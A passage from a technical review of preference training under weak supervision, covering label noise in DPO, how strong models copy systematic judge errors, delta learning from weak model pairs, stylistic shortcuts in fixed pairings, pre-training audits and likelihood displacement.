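For e = 0.2, the best margin is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model learns to favour the better response with a probability of 80%, and more confidence would not reduce its average loss. That loss starts at 0.69 and cannot go below 0.50, so a loss that stalls at 0.50 may be due to errors in the labels rather than a problem with the model. The cap on the margin is a mild restriction in itself, because with β = 0.1 a margin of 1.39 still lets training shift the difference in log-probability between the two responses by 13.9.

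A variant called robust DPO removes the cap. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) gives its loss. For e = 0.2, it is 1.33 times the loss on the label as given minus 0.33 times the loss on the reversed label. Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on correct labels. The method requires knowing e and assumes every pair is equally likely to have a wrong label.

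These results are all averages over many pairs, and they no longer hold if the model trains for so many epochs (full passes through the data) that it memorises individual labels.

### Why systematic errors are worse

A strong model can learn systematic errors because they follow a pattern. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A judge that always picks the longer response then has the same 20% error rate as a judge that flips 20% of the correct labels at random. The table shows how often two rules that the strong model might learn agree with each judge.

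| Rule learned by the strong model | Agreement with random-error judge | Agreement with length judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the better response | 80% | 80% |
| Prefer the longer response | 68% | 100% |

A judge that errs at random and a judge that always prefers the longer response can have the same error rate, so the error rate alone cannot distinguish them. A model still tends to learn about quality from labels with random errors. The length judge, however, mislabels every pair in which the shorter response is better, so a model tends to learn about length from its labels, and more data reinforces this.

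In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared the effects of random and systematic label errors. They trained weak classifiers on science questions using only some of a mid-sized model's internal activations. A strong classifier with access to all the activations could reproduce the weak classifiers exactly, and it hardly improved on them when trained on their labels. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until their accuracy matched the weak classifiers', the strong classifier became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to one weak classifier's labels. The strong classifier trained on these labels ended up about as accurate as the weak classifier had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

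They also made copying trivial on the language tasks by adding the weak model's answer to every prompt as an opinion. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. A milder version of this occurs whenever a judge's mistakes depend on something easy to see in the text. When the researchers put all the errors on the longest prompts, the strong model learned them much faster than it learned a real weak model's errors.

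A systematic error does the most damage when the strong model already tends to make the same error. Geng and colleagues prove this for simple classifiers. They use a linear preference loss to train a strong model to favour one weak model's labels over a weaker one's. Each classifier is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Training moves the strong model along the difference between the two weak ones. If the weak models are 70% and 60% accurate, the strong model is 80% accurate, and the space has more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn weak pairs improve the strong model.

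This happens because random directions in such a large space are almost unrelated. In the same example, if the weak models' mistakes are unrelated to each other, the gain disappears when their difference has a correlation of about 0.16 with the strong model's mistakes. Random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.02. But language models trained on similar text are not random draws, and their mistakes may well be correlated.

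The most accurate scorer is therefore not always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show this for squared loss and linear learners, where the strong model inherits only the errors that its features can express. They construct two situations with the same inputs, weak-model predictions and strong-model predictions, but different correct labels. Training on the first weak model's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Without correct labels, no method can distinguish the two situations better than by guessing. The number of correct labels needed depends on how many differences between weak models remain unsettled, not on the size of the strong model's representation. The proof does not cover fine-tuning a whole language model, but there too, agreement among several weak judges cannot reveal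 a mistake they all share.

### The early evidence from reward models

Burns and colleagues tested weak judges on the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the weak and strong models were close in size. This was the worst result of their three settings, on the task closest to how developers train assistants. They measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences and did not train an assistant with them.

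Overfitting was part of the problem. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning how the weak model tends to err rather than memorising individual labels. Stopping at the point of highest true accuracy raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task, a smaller gain than on the language tasks.

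The rate at which the two models agree gives a minimum for how many of the weak model's mistakes the strong model has copied. If the weak model is 70% accurate and the strong model agrees with it on 85% of test examples, then they share mistakes on at least 15% of the examples, which is half of the weak model's errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the weak model's accuracy in all three settings.

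They also found that larger strong models repeated fewer of the weak model's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to imitate. The reason may be that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to reproduce from limited data. The experiment with the added opinions suggests that this protection disappears when the mistakes are easy to predict.

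The confidence loss, which raised the PGR so much on language tasks, works by letting the strong model disagree. It replaces the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) · weak label + α · strong model's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the weak model gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the strong model gives it 90%, which is counted as 1 in the target. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest models, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Training then reinforces the strong model's prediction instead of pulling it down to 0.3. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so the strong model first learns what the task is from the weak labels.

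The confidence loss made the strong model copy fewer of the weak model's mistakes. It also reduced the need for correct labels to decide when to stop training. When the gap between the models was large, stopping by true accuracy instead of by the weak labels raised PGR by 15 points with ordinary training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. However, this loss reinforces the strong model's existing predictions, including the wrong ones, and it performed slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller strong models. The rounding also requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, which is practical only when there are few possible answers.

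*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) similarly relies on the strong model's confidence. It considers weak models and unlabelled data that both carry a misleading pattern, such as one tied to demographic groups. It proposes retraining the strong model on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on its own and found no improvement.

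### Tests on newer models

Later experiments confirm that a strong model can imitate a weak judge too closely. Yao and colleagues had GPT-2-Base label which response was less harmful in each of 4,000 pairs. GPT-2-Base was 90.95% accurate, and the much larger GPT-2-XL fell below that when it trained on these labels for more epochs. These models are old and small, but the result shows that imitation can leave the strong model worse than its judge.

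Correcting a systematic error requires a second source of information that does not share the error. One method that Wen and colleagues' AI agents found for more recent Qwen models assumes from the start that errors are systematic. It uses features such as the weak model's confidence and whether the untrained strong model favors the same label to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, and then corrects the labels. The method reached a PGR of 0.78, but it brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, because the untrained model's preferences were too faint to correct the labels.

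Uzunoğlu and colleagues get that information from correct labels on a related task. They train a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether its answer is right, and keep only the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. With OLMo2-1B as the weak model, the untrained OLMo2-13B scored 73.8% on general knowledge. Training on randomly selected weak labels raised this to 74.7%, training on the labels the network selected raised it to 80.9%, and training on correct labels raised it to 81.2%. Selecting labels by the weak model's confidence gave only 75.1%.

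The filter is also a scorer, and it learned from thousands of correct answers to other multiple-choice questions. It became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The method therefore suits someone who has good labels for a similar task, but it is not evidence that a weak model can supervise without any good labels.

### Small models as judges of chat responses

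The most favorable results come from Tao and Li. They trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model, on human preferences between chat responses and had it label further pairs. Its labels matched the human ones on 60.6% of those pairs. Yet a large separate reward model scored models trained on its labels about the same as models trained on the human labels, or slightly higher.

The explanation is that the weak judge mostly disagreed with people on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label does little harm. That reward model scored the chosen responses an average of 1.52 points above the rejected ones under the human labels and 1.23 points above them under the weak labels, so the weak labels kept 81% of the average quality gap. If the disagreements, which covered 39.4% of pairs, had been random errors, the formula 1 − 2e predicts that the weak labels would have kept only 21%. By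 the reward model's scores, the weak judge was right in 44.3% of the disagreements, so the human labels were far from perfect too.

Tao and Li then split the pairs by whether the two sets of labels agreed and trained OPT-1.3B on each group, using the weak labels both times.

| Training pairs | Average quality gap | Reward after training | Gain over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.23 | 4.84 | 2.61 |
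| Labels agree | 2.27 | 4.78 | 2.56 |
| Labels disagree | −0.36 | 4.01 | 1.79 |

In the last row's pairs, the chosen responses were slightly worse on average, but training on them still produced more than two thirds of the full gain. This is probably because the model first went through SFT on the chosen responses and was then compared with a model that had no fine-tuning. Much of the gain may come from learning to answer like a chat assistant, which nearly any set of labels would teach. The experiment is therefore less sensitive to the judge's quality than it seems, which may also be why judges ranging from OPT-125M to Llama-3-8B gave such similar results.

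OPT-125M sometimes judged better than GPT-4, but it had trained on human labels from the same dataset, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. The comparison favours training on the task over general ability. Tao and Li argue that their results contradict the poor reward-model results of Burns and colleagues, because accuracy on noisy human preferences is a questionable measure. The noise is a fair concern, but the two experiments measure different things. A strong model can improve at writing responses while still ranking close pairs badly.

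Afzali and colleagues build on this work by giving more weight to pairs the weak judge is more confident about. If the judge gives the chosen response a probability p of being better, the pair's weight is 2p − 1, so a pair at 60% counts for 0.2 and a pair at 90% for 0.8. Since the chance of error is e = 1 − p, this weight equals 1 − 2e, the same quantity that measures the remaining signal under random errors. With human labels for 20% of the data, this method did better than ordinary DPO with human labels for all of it.

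The weight is right only if the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. Afzali and colleagues call the weight well calibrated, but they show only that it lies between 0 and 1. A judge that is confidently wrong about long responses would give its worst labels the most weight. They also report single runs, again scored by a separate reward model. They compared training on only the most confident 30% of pairs with training on human labels for the full set, so both the labels and the pairs changed. Confident pairs probably have larger quality gaps, and human labels might work better on them too.

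Burns and colleagues found that selecting confident labels helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The chat results fit this pattern, since the weak judge's agreement with people was at the low end. The method should help less with a better judge.

### Auditing a scorer before training

A few hundred pairs with carefully checked verdicts are enough for a first audit of any scorer. The overall error rate matters less than how it varies when the pairs are split by response length, topic, the scorer's confidence and which response came first. If a judge is wrong on 20% of all pairs but on 60% of those where the shorter response is better, a model trained on its labels will learn to favour longer responses too much, and collecting more of those labels will not help. Relabelling that group with a better scorer, or leaving it out, removes the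 pattern from the training data.

The pairs that the scorer got wrong are also useful during training, as long as they stay out of the training data. At each saved checkpoint, one can count how many of these mistakes the strong model repeats. If that count and the model's agreement with the scorer on new pairs both rise, the model is learning the scorer's errors, and an earlier checkpoint is probably better.

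## Building preference pairs from weak answers and testing their signal

Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the quality gap between two responses even when neither is better than its own. For the same pairs, SFT on the chosen responses should bring no improvement or do harm, while preference training should lift the model above the quality of those responses. The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist. It can't be used to predict whether a particular set will work, so a user needs to know what distinguishes the sets that do.

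### Experiments with a known gap

Geng and colleagues tested the idea with an exact measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings when a prompt asked for bold sections. The researchers then trained it on 16,384 examples with a fixed number of headings in each response.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
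|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number of headings, as expected. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, although no training response had more than three. In the last two rows, which are controls, reversing the pairs nearly eliminated the headings, and using pairs without a gap changed the number little. The increase was therefore caused by the direction of the gap, not by DPO alone.

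The size of the increase is also a reason for caution. The trained model turned almost every word into a heading because nothing in the pairs indicated how many headings were enough. Overshooting does no harm when the difference between two responses is that one is correct, but it can do a lot of harm when they differ in length, formatting or confidence.

In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own responses to those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so no chosen response could be better than what it already wrote. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven. Reversing the pairs instead lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but the 1.1-point difference between the two orderings suggests that the quality gap between the paired responses contributed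 to it.

### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The larger test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before preference training. Geng and colleagues kept the original prompts and applied the model-size rule to new responses from two small models. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
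| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

The original data used responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in that data 4.44 on average, compared with 3.98 for those from Qwen 2.5 3B. Training on the best weak pairs still matched training on the original data. The weak pairs' 0.4-point lead means little, because their score of 63.4 is the best of several runs with different random seeds. Pairs from the same two Qwen models also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

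However, the "weak" model was better at some skills than the averages suggest. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH problems, while Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 31.2. Qwen also scored higher on TruthfulQA and on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares chat responses. These three tests accounted for about two thirds of the total gain.

The tests on which the smaller model scored lower than Tülu-3-8B-SFT are better evidence for the hypothesis. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, training raised Tülu's score from 71.3 to 78.6, while Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0. The Llama pairs raised Tülu's score on GSM8K from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama 3.2 3B scored only 75.7. But on the three tests where Qwen 2.5 3B trailed Tülu by more than ten points, Tülu gained 2.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points. The method can raise a model above the level of its weak supervisors, but here it did little for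 skills in which they were far behind.

### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues also trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's responses. The strong model's score rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

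The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gave a larger gain than SFT on responses from the 72B model. Once the model writing the chosen responses was about as good as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using a better model added little. Chosen responses from the much weaker 1.5B model gave a smaller gain than expected from their quality gap.

Two of the 21 pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, lowered the score. The strength of the chosen responses cannot fully explain this, because the 72B model also wrote the chosen responses in pairings that helped. In the two harmful pairings, the rejected responses were also far better than the 8B model's own. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid good behaviour, since the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training.

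The plateau may also depend on the test. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics problems. The rejected solutions always came from s1-3B, a small reasoning model, while the chosen ones came from increasingly capable models. A judge rated how well each step followed from the last on a five-point scale, and the average gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Nemotron-8B's mathematics scores barely changed, but its science and programming scores kept rising. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model was already too good at mathematics to gain much there.

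The weakest pairing preferred s1-7B's solutions to s1-3B's without checking any answers. Training on these pairs improved Nemotron-8B about as much as training on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, in which a verifier had separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. SFT on the s1-7B solutions lowered the score, as the delta learning hypothesis predicts.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to reconcile with it. They used Nemotron-4B to write all the solutions and formed four kinds of pairs, in which the chosen solution was either correct or incorrect, and so was the rejected one. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Training it to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse raised its score. They conclude that the pairs mainly teach good reasoning, which a solution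 can contain even if its final answer is wrong. Alternatively, DPO on these solutions may have helped regardless of which one was marked as chosen. Training on pairs in which the chosen solution has the worse reasoning would distinguish the two explanations.

### Why the difference between two weak models can help

The limit on shared mistakes in the classifier theorem of Geng and colleagues comes from a short calculation, which also shows how a worse model can improve a better one. An input x is a list of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each classifier is a direction θ of length 1. It assigns label 1 if θ·x is positive and label 0 otherwise. The correct labels come from a direction θ*. If α is the cosine of the angle between θ and θ*, then

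accuracy = 1 − arccos(α)/π

For a strong model with 80% accuracy, the angle is 36 degrees and the cosine α₀ is 0.81. For weak models with 70% and 60% accuracy, the cosines are 0.59 and 0.31.

The strong model gives label 1 the probability σ(θ·x), so the gradient of ln p(y) is (y − σ(θ·x))x. The linear preference loss subtracts the log-probability of the chosen label from that of the rejected one. The σ terms cancel, and the update for one input is proportional to

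(y_c − y_r) x

where y_c is the better weak model's label and y_r is the worse one's. Inputs on which the weak models agree have no effect. When they disagree, training moves the strong model towards the better one's label.

For normally distributed inputs, the average of y·x points along the direction of the classifier that produced the labels, and its length is the same for every classifier. The average update is therefore proportional to

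v = θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c and θ_r are the directions of the better and the worse weak model. The part of v that points along θ* is 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. It is positive whenever the better weak model really is better, even if both are worse than the strong model.

The rest of v consists of the weak models' errors, which can cancel the benefit. Write e₀ and e_v for the parts of the strong model's direction and of v that are perpendicular to θ*. Differentiating the strong model's cosine at the start of training shows that it improves if

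(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ (e₀ · e_v) > 0

The first term is the useful signal, 0.28 × (1 − 0.65), or about 0.096. It shrinks as the strong model gets better. With the same weak models and a strong model at 95% accuracy, it would be only 0.007.

The second term is positive, and therefore harmful, when the difference between the weak models points towards mistakes the strong model already makes. The length of e₀ is 0.59. If the two weak models' errors are unrelated, the length of e_v is √(0.81² + 0.95²), or about 1.25. The second term is then 0.81 × 0.59 × 1.25, or about 0.59, times the cosine between e₀ and e_v. This term outweighs the useful signal when that cosine is above about 0.16.

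Even with a cosine of zero, the gain in this example is tiny. The strong model peaks at 80.2% accuracy and falls back below 80% after about twice as much training. If training never stopped, the model would end up pointing along v, with 57% accuracy, worse than either weak model. The theorem therefore explains why weak pairs can help and why training on them should stop early, but it does not explain a gain of six points.

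### Whether related models meet the condition

The theorem's random draws make the cosine very likely to stay below 0.16 when there are many dimensions, but Geng and colleagues do not measure it for real language models in their experiments.

Shared mistakes are not always harmful, because only the difference between the weak models counts. Let a be the cosine between the strong model's errors and those of the better weak model, and b the same for the worse one. In the example above, training does harm if

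0.81a − 0.95b > 0.20

If both weak models resemble the strong one equally, with a = b = 0.4, the left side is −0.06 and the shared errors help slightly. If only the better weak model resembles it, with a = 0.4 and b = 0, the left side is 0.32 and training makes the strong model worse. It would therefore be risky to take the chosen responses from a close relative of the strong model and the rejected ones from an unrelated model.

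It also helps if the weak models resemble each other. If the cosine between their errors is 0.9, most of the errors cancel and the length of e_v falls from 1.25 to 0.42. The limit then rises from 0.16 to about 0.49, and the best achievable accuracy rises from 80.2% to 81.6%. This may be a reason to use two sizes of one model family.

When Llama-3.1-8B learned to prefer its own responses, the better "weak" model was the strong model itself, so a was 1 and the random-draw assumption failed completely. In the linear theory, an 80% model trained this way against a 60% model improves only if b is above 0.24. The two Llama models are closely related, so the small gain is compatible with the theory, but unrelated errors cannot explain it.

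Two models from the same family don't always produce useful preference pairs, though. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on pairs that preferred a 7B ZeroSearch model's answers to a 3B one's lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions. The paper suggests that the two ZeroSearch models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and adapted differently.

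### Use in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (December 2025), a report on a family of open models, describes using delta learning to train released models. For 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both with their reasoning written out. A 7B development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this stage. SFT on the chosen responses lowered all ten scores and brought the average down to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9. The largest gain from DPO was 7.5 points, on competition mathematics, but the IFEval score fell by 4.5 points.

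The chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2, well above the model being trained, so they were not weak in the sense of the delta learning hypothesis. The result shows that a contrast between responses can still be useful when imitation has stopped working. It is weaker evidence on whether two models below the one being trained would have been enough.

The gain also lasted through later training. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model that had gone through DPO averaged 74.1, compared with 71.9 for one that had gone straight from SFT to reinforcement learning, though each score came from a single run. For the Olmo 3 models that answer without long reasoning, the developers combined such pairs with pairs ranked by a language model and found that adding either kind improved on what the other achieved alone.

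### When a fixed pair of models failed

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) report much less favourable results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with a preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT in which many models had written the responses and a language model had ranked them. They then made a second version with the same prompts but new responses from Qwen3-4B (chosen) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected). They trained six models on each version for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs. The table gives the average change over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

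| Model in training | Original data | Qwen3-4B over 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Other choices of the two models made little difference to the results. Curci and colleagues tested four more pairings from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families on four of the six models. Averaged over all five pairings, the gains were between 0.14 and 0.82 points. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the prompts were designed for, gained 4.80 points from the original data and lost an average of 0.14 with the five pairings.

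Their explanation is that a fixed pair of models makes the chosen response recognisable by its style. Suppose the model writing the chosen responses uses a certain feature, such as bullet points, with probability p_c, and the other model uses it with probability p_r. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when the two responses don't differ in it, identifies the chosen response with accuracy

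½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the accuracy is 70%. More data do not help, because every new pair contains the same bias.

The bias can also be invisible in the dataset as a whole. For example, the first model might use bullet points in 80% of its mathematics responses and 20% of its programming responses, and the second model might do the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, both models use bullet points half the time, but bullet point use still identifies the chosen response with 80% accuracy within each subject. A strong model can tell the subjects apart and learn both shortcuts.

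Curci and colleagues found such shortcuts in their data. In the Qwen3-4B and 0.6B pairs, the chosen response was the longer one 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original dataset. They also trained a classifier on eleven formatting features, excluding length, of responses to GSM8K problems. It ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

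During training, the strong models ranked the fixed-pair data correctly about 27% more often than the original data, but improved less on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the models exploited the shortcuts. The result fits that explanation, but a model would also find pairs easier to rank if their quality gap were larger or more consistent. Curci and colleagues assume the quality gap was the same in both datasets, but it may not have been, because they replaced all the responses.

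A more direct test varied the models that wrote the responses without adding a judge. With three models for the chosen responses and four for the rejected ones, all from the earlier pairings, three of the four strong models gained 0.2 to 0.4 points more than with a single pairing. A pool of nine models in three tiers of ability, including three from the earlier pairings, worked better for three of the four. Gemma2-2B's average gain rose from 0.82 points with a single pairing to 2.00 with this pool, but Mistral-7B's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Models from the middle tier wrote both chosen and rejected responses, so their style was a less reliable clue to which response was chosen. Greater variety solved only part of the problem, since all four models still gained much less from this pool than from the original data.

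The strength of the rejected responses may also explain part of the results. OLMo2-1B-SFT scored 52% on GSM8K, but in three of the five pairings the rejected responses came from models that scored 67% or 80%. Those three pairings lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's average by 0.4 to 0.9 points, while the two pairings with Qwen3-0.6B raised it by 0.5 and 0.7. This resembles the two harmful pairings in Geng and colleagues' experiments. But the pattern did not hold for Qwen2-1.5B, which gained most from the two OLMo pairings, so it cannot explain all the results.

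In the best data of Geng and colleagues, which preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from 1.5B, the chosen responses were slightly shorter than the rejected ones, averaging 709 tokens against 777, so preferring longer responses would not have worked as a shortcut. Curci and colleagues did not test that pairing on their prompts and models, and the two studies had no other pair in common. Until someone tests it there, success with one pair of models is weak evidence that another will work.

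### Pairs that differ from one action on

When the responses are trajectories, another way to remove irrelevant differences is to compare attempts that begin identically. The trajectory tree of Ye and colleagues does this by forming a preference pair where two attempts diverge. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so its implicit reward is a sum:

r(trajectory) = β Σ ln(p(action)/q(action))

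The terms for shared actions are the same in both trajectories and cancel in the DPO loss. If two trajectories of eight actions share the first six, the loss depends only on the last two actions of each.

Two attempts without a common beginning may differ in almost every action. Suppose a household agent fails because it picks up a plate instead of a bowl, while a successful attempt happens to search the kitchen in a different order. Training on this pair would teach the model to prefer the successful attempt's search order as well as the right object. Pairing attempts that are identical until the agent picks up an object avoids this. Such a pair still doesn't isolate a single decision, because all later actions also affect training, and the first difference may not have caused the failure.

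Ye and colleagues tested the benefit of shared beginnings once, with Llama3-8B in AlfWorld. The model scored 59.7 after SFT on expert trajectories, 60.4 after DPO on randomly paired attempts, and 61.9 after DPO on pairs from the tree. They write that this "confirms" that shared beginnings provide much clearer training signals, as their theorem assumes.

The test is far too small to confirm it. On AlfWorld's 134 unseen tasks, the three scores correspond to 80, 81 and 83 solved tasks, and tree pairs beat random pairs by two tasks. The evidence would be strongest if the models disagreed on only those two tasks, but two equally good models would still differ by that much half the time. If the models disagreed on 10% of tasks, reliably detecting a true advantage of 1.5 points would take about 3,500 tasks.

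The cancellation is therefore the main reason to use pairs with shared beginnings. Preferring such pairs is still reasonable when the attempts provide them, since building the tree takes little work. But making several attempts from each point of divergence is worthwhile, because one success and one failure may differ only by luck.

### Checks before training

A useful first step is to score the strong model and both weak models on each skill the training should improve. The weak model that writes the chosen responses should score higher on that skill than the one that writes the rejected responses. If the model writing the rejected responses scores well above the strong model, the pairs may resemble those that did harm. If correct answers are available, one can also compare how often each weak model repeats the strong model's mistakes. If the better weak model repeats many more of them than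 the worse one, that is a warning sign.

The next check is whether the two answers in each pair differ in quality. In the data of *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, comparing final answers with the correct ones could rank only 18% to 24% of the pairs, mostly because both answers were wrong in the rest. Among the pairs it could rank, the larger model was right in 85% to 89% of those from agent tasks but in only about 66% of those from reasoning tasks. Even when one model scores higher on average on a benchmark, many pairs can therefore show no visible difference in quality, and many others can have the wrong label.

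Prompts that produce no difference are also common in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. In *DeltaPrompts*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from a teacher and a student on problems about charts and documents. The two gave the same distribution of answers for up to 69% of the questions, and training on these questions soon stopped helping. The equivalent for preference pairs is to sample several answers from both weak models and look for prompts on which the models' answers differ. Discarding all the other prompts is risky, because those that remain may be too similar to one another. Such filtering reduced a measure of diversity by up to 29% in Jung and colleagues' data.

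If a trusted judge is available, it can also rate how large the gap is between the two answers in each pair. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in how well the steps followed from each other worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. The judge was a 120-billion-parameter model, so this is no longer purely weak supervision.

Training a simple classifier to identify the chosen response from length and formatting alone can reveal shortcuts. Its accuracy should be reported separately for each subject, and all responses to one prompt should go on the same side of the split between training and test data. High accuracy does not prove that the pairs are bad, since better responses may need more steps and therefore more text. Adding more pairs in which the trusted judge prefers the response that the classifier would reject, with the judge's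 labels, makes the shortcut less reliable. The classifier will miss differences in content, including sycophancy, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces to preference pairs of this kind.

A small pilot run then tests the signal directly. Lee and colleagues got a measurable gain from 1,000 selected pairs. The pilot should train separate copies of the strong model on the pairs as labelled, on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and on pairs in which one weak model wrote both responses. It should include low learning rates, because Curci and colleagues found that 10⁻⁶ often did severe damage with fixed-pair data and that 10⁻⁷ often worked best.

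If the labelled pairs raise the score on the task and the reversed pairs lower it, the gap between the responses is probably useful. If all three versions raise the score by a similar amount, the gain has little to do with which response was better. If the model learns to rank new pairs almost perfectly but its score on the task doesn't change, it has probably learned to recognise which model wrote the response. Training on more pairs from the same two models would only reinforce that.

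## Training on the pairs: signal lost and traits passed on by accident

Pairs that pass these checks can still produce a worse model. Training may lose the quality signal because of its settings or because of where DPO moves probability. The strong model may also learn some other difference between the chosen and rejected responses that nobody meant to teach.

### When both responses become less likely

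The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other responses, so the harm depends on which ones gain it.

The simplest experiment trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with responses one token long. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". Displacement can therefore occur without long responses or conflicts between training examples.

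The cause lies in how a language model picks a token. The model turns the prompt into a vector, the hidden embedding, and takes its inner product with a fixed-length vector for each token. The larger the inner product, the more probable the token. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

Suppose these vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.2, −1), which points slightly towards agreement. Moving the hidden embedding by that difference might take "No" from 60% to 51%, "Yes" from 38% to 48% and "Never" from 2% to 0.6%. "No" is now 85 times as probable as "Never" instead of 30 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. If the embedding moves five times as far, "Yes" reaches 82%. This example keeps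 the token vectors fixed, whereas Razin and colleagues let training change them.

For longer responses, they derive a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. If c is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the chosen response, and r is the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

CHES = c·r − c·c

CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity, and a higher score means more displacement. Computing it takes one pass over the data and no training. Razin and colleagues trained models on 512-pair sets with different CHES scores. Training on higher-scoring sets always lowered the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring sets raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

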